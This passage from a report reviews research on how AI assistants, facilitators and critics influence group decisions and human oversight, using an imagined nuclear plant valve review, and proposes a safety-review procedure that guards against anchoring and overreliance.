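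In 1986 Daniel Isenberg reviewed 33 results from 21 articles to compare two explanations for why discussion moves groups further toward the side they already prefer. One is that people hear arguments they hadn't thought of, most of which support that side. The other is social comparison, in which people learn where their colleagues stand and shift their own positions to look at least as committed to the group's values. Isenberg concluded that both contribute, but that the arguments tend to have the larger effect.

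An invented example shows how arguments alone could do this. Suppose the group at the valve meeting collectively knows six reasons to run the plant and three to shut it down, but each member knows only two reasons to run and one to stop. Each member starts with a balance of one reason in favour of running. If they share everything they know, each ends with a balance of three. If the system engineer then asks an assistant to justify running and it adds four new reasons, the balance rises to seven. If the shift manager had instead asked it what could go wrong and it had added four reasons to stop, the balance would have been one in favour of stopping.

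An assistant that supplies arguments could therefore make a group more or less cautious, depending on the request and the group's starting position. People who take INPO's rule seriously should often start out cautious. At the valve meeting, though, the maintenance manager wants to run, a shutdown costs $2 million, and the engineer who types the request knows both facts. Counting reasons is also crude, since one scan that shows a crack should outweigh all six reasons to run.

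Group discussion does not always polarize people. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado where, after talking among themselves, liberals moved left and conservatives moved right, but it also cites recent work in which well-structured discussion made like-minded groups more moderate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirms that deliberative polls, which give a mixed group of citizens balanced briefing material and a moderator, narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. One-to-one conversations with a language model showed no such effect, although 44 percent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. A safety review has a chair and a shared packet of documents, so it may resemble a deliberative poll more than a free discussion. It would lose some of that advantage if the packet opened with a draft arguing for one option.

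In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then had them either talk to peers or use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate. Luck plays a large part in whether a forecast for one share is right, so the opposite shifts in opinion are better evidence than the difference in accuracy. Those shifts fit the worry that an assistant could replace a conversation that would have made people more careful.

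### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also fail to bring out what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's good points, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only if members pool facts that each holds alone.

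Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. They also mentioned more of the facts that everybody knew than of the facts that only one person knew, by two standard deviations.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up 30 percent of the time. A fact known to all eight people in a room comes up far more often:

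1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94

Suppose the eighth person at the valve meeting is a maintenance technician, there to answer questions. Only the technician knows that the plant has repaired this valve twice in three years. The file shows one repair because a colleague logged the other under a neighbouring valve's number. Two repairs in three years suggest that something other than ordinary wear, such as a bent stem, keeps damaging the seat. The assistant, which has only the shared file, writes that the valve has needed one repair and that its condition is consistent with normal wear.

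All eight people have now read about the single repair, so it has a 94 percent chance of coming up. The other repair has at most a 30 percent chance. The technician may assume that the engineers know about it, or that a finished history wouldn't leave out anything important. If either assumption halves the chance to 15 percent, the group decides without discussing that repair in 85 percent of such meetings. The file had this gap before anyone used an assistant, but a system engineer who had to write the history by hand might have phoned the technician to ask what the repair involved.

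The technician may also speak up but have little effect. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people discount information that contradicts their first preference and give it more weight when another member confirms it. Nobody else in the room can confirm the missing repair, so unless the chair sends someone to find the work order, the group has only the technician's memory to weigh against a written history.

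An assistant that drafts the conclusion from meeting notes could repeat the mistake. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), Imel, Charradi and colleagues gave small language models notes from discussions among AI agents and asked the models to decide. They used HiddenBench, a collection of hidden-profile tasks from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). One model chose correctly 6 percent of the time when the notes held only the shared facts, which was worse than with no notes. Its accuracy was 91 percent when the notes held only facts that only one agent had known.

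That contrast is large because the designers of such tasks make the shared facts misleading. When Imel and colleagues varied who held the useful facts, notes that favoured rare facts did no better on average than a random selection. Always recording what only one person said would therefore help only when that person's fact matters. The models also gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. In the classic hidden-profile arrangement, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. If larger models have the same tendency, minutes that attribute the second repair to the technician alone could lead an assistant to play it down.

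An assistant in the meeting could also ask the technician, but its question would have to be specific. In one test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a model had to approve a convoy's route to a town called Riverside, which was under evacuation orders. It asked its teammates for general updates and approved the route. A question about river levels or safety in Riverside that night would have prompted a teammate to share the alert. At the valve meeting, the technician might not respond to "Does anyone have anything to add?" but would answer "How many times have you repaired this valve?"

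### Confident speakers and early conclusions

The technician may also sound less sure than the draft. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two fictitious financial advisers, one who stated moderate probabilities and one who was overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. This habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic. It works reasonably well among colleagues who have learned whose confidence to trust, but badly with a language model, because the model's tone need not match its chance of being right, as Steyvers and colleagues showed.

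Groupthink is better known but has weaker evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that members of close-knit groups suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and used the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961 as a leading example. His evidence came mostly from case studies of disasters, which have the same hindsight problem as accident reports. Laboratory tests have given the theory only partial support. In an experiment Matie Flowers published in 1977, teams whose leaders promoted their own solution early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the teams were close-knit made no clear difference.

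If that result carries over, the valve group's friendliness matters less than how soon somebody announces a conclusion. When a packet opens with a finished recommendation, members can read a conclusion before the meeting starts. Flowers studied leaders, though, and people may find it easier to contradict a document than a boss.

### Two people watching one aid

An automated aid can also weaken the protection that a second person should provide. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) reports a further experiment with the flight simulator described earlier, comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

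If a student working alone misses 1.85 of six events, or 31 percent, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10 percent (0.31²), or 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large. The pairs therefore lost most of the benefit of a second observer, as in the earlier calculation about reviewers who read the same draft.

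The second student, who acted as co-pilot, was a fairly weak check, however. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Reviewers at a plant have more time and can all object, but they also have other work and may give a colleague's packet only part of their attention.

Stein cites this kind of result as a risk for nuclear reviews and calls it diffusion of responsibility, where each reviewer assumes somebody else has checked the assistant's output. He credits it to the same source he uses for research on accountability, but the comparison of crews with individuals is in the 2000 paper by Skitka and colleagues. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment counted errors and didn't test why the second person didn't help.

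In 2023 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues asked people to predict, alone or in groups, whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI model's prediction. Groups followed the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overruled a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. The model gave only a prediction, so the study didn't test the effect of an assistant that also gives arguments.

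### Assistants that run the discussion

In several recent experiments, a language model acted as a facilitator, managing a discussion without contributing facts or opinions. Two of them used hidden profiles and facilitators that didn't know the right answer, and their results differed. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event, while Córdova and colleagues asked groups of three to choose the best candidate for a university job.

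| | Choosing a city | Choosing a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 281 | 138 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What it did | Wrote every 90 seconds, drew out quiet members, kept a list of pros and cons | Summarised, prompted quiet members or challenged early agreement, when it judged that this would help |
| Correct choice without AI | 31% | 33% |
| Correct choice with AI | 23% | 57% |

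In the city experiment, the AI facilitator helped people share what they knew. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39 percent of those without it. The groups with AI also discussed about three more of the 30 facts. But they were no more likely to choose the right city, and the drop from 31 to 23 percent was small enough to be chance. If these groups had simply added up the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen correctly.

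The facilitators and the tasks both differed in many ways. In the city experiment, every member's information favoured the same wrong city. In the candidate experiment, each member's information favoured a different person, so members had to share what they knew before they could agree. A valve meeting in which everyone has read the same draft in favour of running looks more like the city experiment, where the facilitator didn't improve the decision.

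The improvement in the candidate experiment may also be partly due to groups agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and members earned a bonus for doing so. With either type of facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. If half of the unaided groups were unanimous, about 17 percent of unaided groups would have agreed on a wrong candidate. With the private facilitator, that share would have risen to about 24 percent, even though correct decisions also became more common. If more of the unaided groups were unanimous, the facilitator would look better. In a safety review, it would matter a great deal whether an assistant also makes groups more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

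How the AI facilitator communicated affected what people revealed. Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate. A facilitator that wrote to the whole group raised this to 2.3. One that wrote to each member privately raised it only to 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance, although these groups made the right choice just as often. Even when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, more than half of the private facts went unmentioned, and the technician's second repair could easily be among them.

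A facilitator can also influence the outcome without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't bring the members significantly closer to agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. They also said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The researchers found the shifts in an exploratory analysis, so other experiments need to confirm them. If they are real, a group's satisfaction with its assistant is poor evidence that the assistant was neutral.

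### What the group talks about

An assistant can affect a discussion without arguing for an option. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 20 teams of three or four solved a puzzle while a voice assistant read out scripted remarks. After each remark, the teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, and they adopted some of its terms, even though most participants didn't trust it and 77 percent didn't regard it as a member of the team. Similarly, a draft that spends two pages on the licence limit might lead the valve group to discuss the limit instead of the repairs, even if nobody believes everything in the draft.

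The effect may depend on the proportion of AI participants. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an abstract shape to one another in random pairs over 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the descriptions became 8 percent more alike than in groups without AI. When one in three was, they became 23 percent less alike, and people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. If one assistant joined the seven regular members of the valve meeting, it would be one participant in eight. If three or four members each brought text from their own assistant, the share would be about a third. However, describing a shape has no right answer, whereas engineers can measure a valve's true condition.

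Agreement among several assistants can also look like independent confirmation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which 348 people received advice from panels of AI advisers. People relied too much on the advice when the advisers agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. If a plant consults three assistants that are built on similar models and given the same incomplete repair file, all three may make the same mistake.

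### Dissent from junior members

The technician has less authority than anyone else at the table, which makes it harder to object. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, the junior could privately send an objection to an AI system, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. Juniors participated more, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. When the system acted as a devil's advocate and wrote only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and satisfaction rose.

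An anonymous channel might still reveal the second repair, and avoiding an accident is worth making one technician uncomfortable. But "the valve may have had further repairs" would be much less persuasive as an assistant's guess than as evidence from the person who did the work.

Challenges from an AI don't always improve a group's mood. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, placed AI teammates in three-person teams without telling the 905 human participants. Contrarian teammates made people feel less safe about speaking and lowered the quality of discussion, while supportive ones raised it. One possible reason for the difference from the junior-senior experiment is that the devil's advocate there was openly an AI and mostly asked questions, while Yan's participants often thought a person was contradicting them. A supportive assistant may well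 be more pleasant to work with, but at the valve meeting it could encourage the group to approve the draft.

### The missing trials

None of these experiments used a working safety team, and none ended in a decision about whether to stop or proceed. Most participants were strangers who typed to one another for 5 to 15 minutes, did not have to answer to a manager afterwards, and could earn a bonus of a dollar or two. The experiments measured whether a group found the right answer, agreed or felt satisfied, so they can't show whether an assistant moves a group away from the cautious choice. Córdova and colleagues cite one experiment in which professionals from a single company developed product ideas. An AI teammate helped individuals do about as well as teams, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

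The assistants also had a different job from the one nuclear developers plan. The facilitators did not recommend an answer, whereas a drafting tool gives everyone a recommendation before they meet. To test a drafting tool, researchers could run the comparison proposed earlier between engineers with and without an assistant, and tell only one member of each group about a second repair. They would record whether anyone mentioned the repair and whether the group voted to shut down. They would also need cases in which running was the right choice, because otherwise an assistant that made every group shut down would appear perfect.

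Simulated engineers would be cheaper to study than real ones, but probably a poor substitute. When *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* recreated the polarization experiment with AI agents, one change to the agents' instructions produced more discussion without the predicted increase in polarization. Discussion may affect polarization differently in real groups of engineers than in groups of agents or online strangers.

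## Trials of safeguards

Siddique's model predicts that human-first review finds far more hazards than AI-first review, and researchers have tested the human-first order with working experts. They have also tried forcing people to think before they accept advice, holding them accountable, and adding a critic. Most of these trials measured whether people gave the right answer. A safeguard can improve accuracy without making anyone more cautious, for example by helping reviewers reject false alarms.

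### Judging before seeing the advice

Human-first review is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI model's answers next to the image. The other eight entered their own diagnosis before seeing the model's answers and could then revise it.

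| Share of findings | AI answers shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Non-critical findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 76% | 65% |
| Critical findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 67% | 65% |
| Real findings missed | 16% | 17% |

Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. The share of missed findings, the closest thing here to a measure of caution, also barely changed.

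The radiologists who decided first changed their minds on only about 5 percent of the findings where they disagreed with the AI, and on those findings they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. An engineer who has already written "ordinary wear" might dismiss the report of the broken valve just as easily. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar habit among psychologists, who accepted an AI tool's recommendations more readily when these matched their own judgment.

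AI-first review can produce better results when the assistant is better than its users. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75 percent without the model, 82 percent when they answered first and then revised, and 85 percent when they could use the model from the start. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is unlikely to be. The model alone scored 87 percent and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors risked little by following it.

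The same trial exposed a flaw that a plant could easily repeat. Doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the model, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model analysed the same cases without the doctors' answers. The system engineer should therefore leave "ordinary wear" out of the request.

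Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct first judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public judged criminal cases from witness statements, with assessments from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about one case in three. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 percent got it right. After seeing the assessment, they had to confirm or change their verdicts, and only 43 percent of their final verdicts were right. That was not significantly better than the 34 percent in the group that saw the assessment first. A second experiment with 260 people also found no difference between the two groups' final verdicts. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller loss among people reading X-rays, whose accuracy fell by 4.8 points after wrong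 feedback and rose by 13.4 after correct feedback.

In the criminal cases, participants wrote down the right answers before they saw the AI's mistake, but the procedure let them overwrite those answers. A plant could avoid this by keeping the first judgments in the packet. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an outside auditor or a committee, should settle any disagreement between the person and the AI.

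Comparing two judgments can't reveal an error that both contain. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, people saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted theirs. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, people kept their answer 84 percent of the time. But in 26 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had made the same mistake, so they received no warning. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes the same limit for arbitration between doctors and software that examine photographs of the eye.

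Having people review first is practical. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* reports that many approved imaging products already have the radiologist read first. But reviewers may still see the AI's conclusion too early. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* describes a screening programme whose list of pending cases displayed the AI's "normal" tag, and some radiologists chose which software to read a case in after seeing the tag. At a plant, a file name such as "Leak evaluation – acceptable to run" could reveal the assistant's conclusion before the engineer starts the review.

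People may also resist getting AI assistance only after making their own judgment. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts were more accurate when they used the AI afterwards as a quality check, but this took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI from the start.

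### Forced thinking

Designers can also add features that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such features cognitive forcing functions. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

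When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forced thinking reduced the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 percent. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent, compared with 49 percent among people who worked without AI. Forced thinking therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. Over all the questions, accuracy was about the same with forced thinking (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forced thinking also made people reject correct advice. It mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, and participants tended to do worst on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system most.

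Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced thinking failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Predicting violence is closer to a safety decision than choosing ingredients is.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review a generative AI model's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking what would happen if one step changed worked less well, although participants considered it more helpful, and asking both questions didn't help further. At the valve meeting, asking "What does this draft assume about the leak?" would lead reviewers directly to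 the claim that the leak is steady. A form with ten such questions might help less than that one alone.

People also need a quick way to check a model's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

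Few of these trials could show a change in caution, because in most of them no answer was safer than the others. One exception was a trial with pharmacists. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports that when the AI displayed its uncertainty, pharmacists more often rejected correctly filled medications that it advised them to accept. They became more cautious and, in those cases, less accurate. A pharmacist can refill a bottle in minutes, but a similar change at a nuclear plant could cause unnecessary shutdowns.

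### Answering for the decision

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiments. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Stein takes this as evidence that people need to feel responsible, and that this protects them more than complying with a procedure does. In their cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with.

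Nuclear guidance already requires single-point accountability, but for a different person than in the simulator, where the students who had to answer for the result also watched the gauges. At the valve meeting, the plant manager answers for the decision, while seven other people do most of the checking. A system engineer who thinks the manager is responsible may even check less. Stein proposes that whoever approves an AI-generated finding should answer for it. One named person would then sign a statement that the draft's leak rate matches the readings.

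Requiring a signature is easy, but signing can become a formality. It also encourages accuracy more than caution. A plant manager has to explain every $2 million shutdown but rarely has an accident to explain, so accountability for results alone could encourage the manager to keep the plant running. To encourage caution, the plant would also have to hold the manager accountable for the reasoning behind the decision, especially the evidence that running was safe.

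### Real and appointed dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied whether assigning someone to disagree gives a group the benefits of real dissent. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than a person playing devil's advocate. Appointing an advocate could even backfire, because group members responded by thinking of more support for the view they already held. In a safety review, a shift manager who really doubts a valve is therefore probably more useful than a licensing engineer whom the chair has told to argue for a shutdown.

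In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues used a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions. Each group received a recommendation from another AI model, and the advocate challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. Advocates that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups follow good advice and reject bad advice, usually without much extra work. The trial again measured accuracy rather than caution, since this kind of advocate would challenge a recommendation to stop as readily as a recommendation to run.

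A plant could instead use an assistant that always argues for a shutdown. Because it would do so even if the valve was sound, its argument would not by itself be evidence of a fault. After ten such arguments and ten uneventful runs, many engineers would probably stop reading them. The arguments could also falsely reassure the reviewers, because the minutes would show that the group had heard the other side.

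This discounting should affect specific facts less, so the assistant could list unanswered questions that someone can settle with a document or a measurement, and return an empty list if it finds none. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a related approach, evaluative AI, in which software gives evidence about each possible answer but no recommendation.

Before language models were common, Weaver, Gwynne and St. John (2018) designed a display on this principle for drilling crews. It shows the plausible explanations for abnormal readings, including dangerous possibilities that the crew might overlook. The researchers called early evaluations promising and sketched a version for nuclear control rooms. On Deepwater Horizon, such a display could have listed both gas entering the well and the bladder effect as possible explanations.

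### AI models as critics

The researchers who studied the consultants recommend "judge agents", language models that criticise another model's output, but Walsh reports no test of them. Research on software gives the idea some support. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, though it also invented some. People who worked with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. A programmer can often confirm a bug by running the code, whereas an engineer may have to shut down the reactor to confirm a crack in a valve.

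A critic is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose wrong answers at random, they would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

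Suppose the draft omits ten hazards. If the critic shares the drafting assistant's blind spots for six of them and catches half of the other four, it finds only two. A plant could help the critic find more by giving it different records, such as the raw work orders, and by withholding the draft until the critic has made its own list.

### Checking whether people still check

The safeguards above may weaken as people get used to them. Stein proposes three ways to detect this: planted errors, records of how often reviewers accept the assistant's findings, and periodic reviews without AI.

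Airport security has long used planted errors. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Aviation training also uses deliberate failures. Stein reports that these reduce automation bias more than warnings alone, but don't eliminate it. In a practice case, a facility could remove the broken valve from an assistant's search results and see who looks for it elsewhere. If the error were planted in a real review, someone would have to correct it before the decision.

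A single plant may test too few errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate precisely. If it inserts 20 deliberate errors in a year and reviewers catch 12, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. The industry would learn more by pooling results from many plants. It should also count errors that favour keeping the plant running separately, since reviewers may catch fewer of those.

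Acceptance rates are easier to collect but ambiguous. Suppose 10 percent of an assistant's findings are wrong and reviewers correct 60 percent of those, so they change 6 percent of all findings. If they later change only 3 percent, the assistant's error rate may have fallen to 5 percent, or reviewers may be correcting only 30 percent of its errors. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 percent of the time with a tool that predicts reoffending. Only about two in ten of the prisoners the tool rated as high risk reoffended. This suggests that the officials deferred too much, although they may have been right to accept most of the low ratings.

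Trials could gather more detail by logging how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied too much on a model kept returning to its answers during a quiz, while others read them once and then worked alone.

Reviews without AI preserve skill and show what people can still do unaided, as long as the plant also maintains its databases and manual methods. But people may carry an assistant's errors into these reviews. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI gave wrong advice about samples with 60 percent dark cells.

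| Errors on those samples | With the AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No warning that the AI could be wrong | 35% | 24% |
| Warning that the AI could be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning hardly helped while people had the AI, but it reduced the number of errors they carried over into later work without it. A plant that wants to know how well its engineers review without an assistant should therefore assess them before they start using one.

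### A procedure for the valve review

The procedure below combines the better supported measures. It involves eight people, including the maintenance technician who knows about the second repair.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system engineer circulates the readings, drawings and repair history without a conclusion | Reasoning from the trials on anchoring |
| 2 | Each person privately writes down what could go wrong, what is unknown, and whether they would run the plant | Trials with individuals, with mixed results |
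| 3 | The assistant receives the same packet without these notes and lists gaps, each with a source and none with a recommendation | Trials for withholding the notes and for adding sources; reasoning for the list of gaps |
| 4 | The engineer with no stake in the outcome combines the lists, and each item stays open until someone settles it with evidence | Reasoning |
| 5 | The chair asks, "What shows that we can safely run for eight more weeks?" | Reasoning from the guidance and the accident investigations |
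| 6 | The plant manager decides and records the reasons, and a named person signs for each item they checked | A simulator experiment and industry guidance |

Step 2 gives the technician a reason to mention the second repair before reading a history that omits it. In step 3, the assistant may find the broken valve at another plant. The lists stay separate until step 4, so the technician doesn't have to defend a memory against a finished argument. The question in step 5 keeps the burden of proof on the maintenance manager, and the chair can repeat that question if someone asks, "Can you prove it will fail?" But the procedure will probably miss the repair if the technician doesn't think it is worth mentioning.

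The whole procedure is a proposal, and the benefits of its steps may not add together, just as two questions did no better than one in Ghosh and colleagues' trial. It is likely to favour caution more than the individual measures do, because every open item counts against running until someone settles it. For the same reason, a long list of trivial gaps could delay a sound decision.

### Whether the extra steps are worth the time

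These steps could easily use up the time the assistant saves. If eight people each spend half an hour on their notes and a quarter of an hour on the list of gaps, that takes six hours of staff time. The trials of individuals found smaller delays. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues' doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a group, every member spends the extra time.

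Stein replies by proposing to require an independent first judgment only where an undetected error would have serious consequences. Six hours at $150 an hour cost $900. If the procedure lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one in two million, it saves $1,000 on average, which is more than it costs. To break even on a change that could cause at most $100,000 of damage, it would have to lower the chance of that damage by 0.9 percentage points, which is much less likely.

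Experts may already be most careful when the stakes are high, which would reduce the benefit of deciding first. In the X-ray trial, deciding first made a clear difference for non-critical findings and almost none for critical ones. But those radiologists had a list of critical findings to check, whereas reviewers at a plant often have to discover what the critical hazard is.

The plant also has to decide which reviews get the full procedure, and it should do so before anyone reads the assistant's draft. The worst credible outcome is a better criterion than the estimated probability, which may come from that draft. Otherwise, a draft that wrongly describes the leak as small and steady could also lead the plant to skip the steps that would have caught the mistake.
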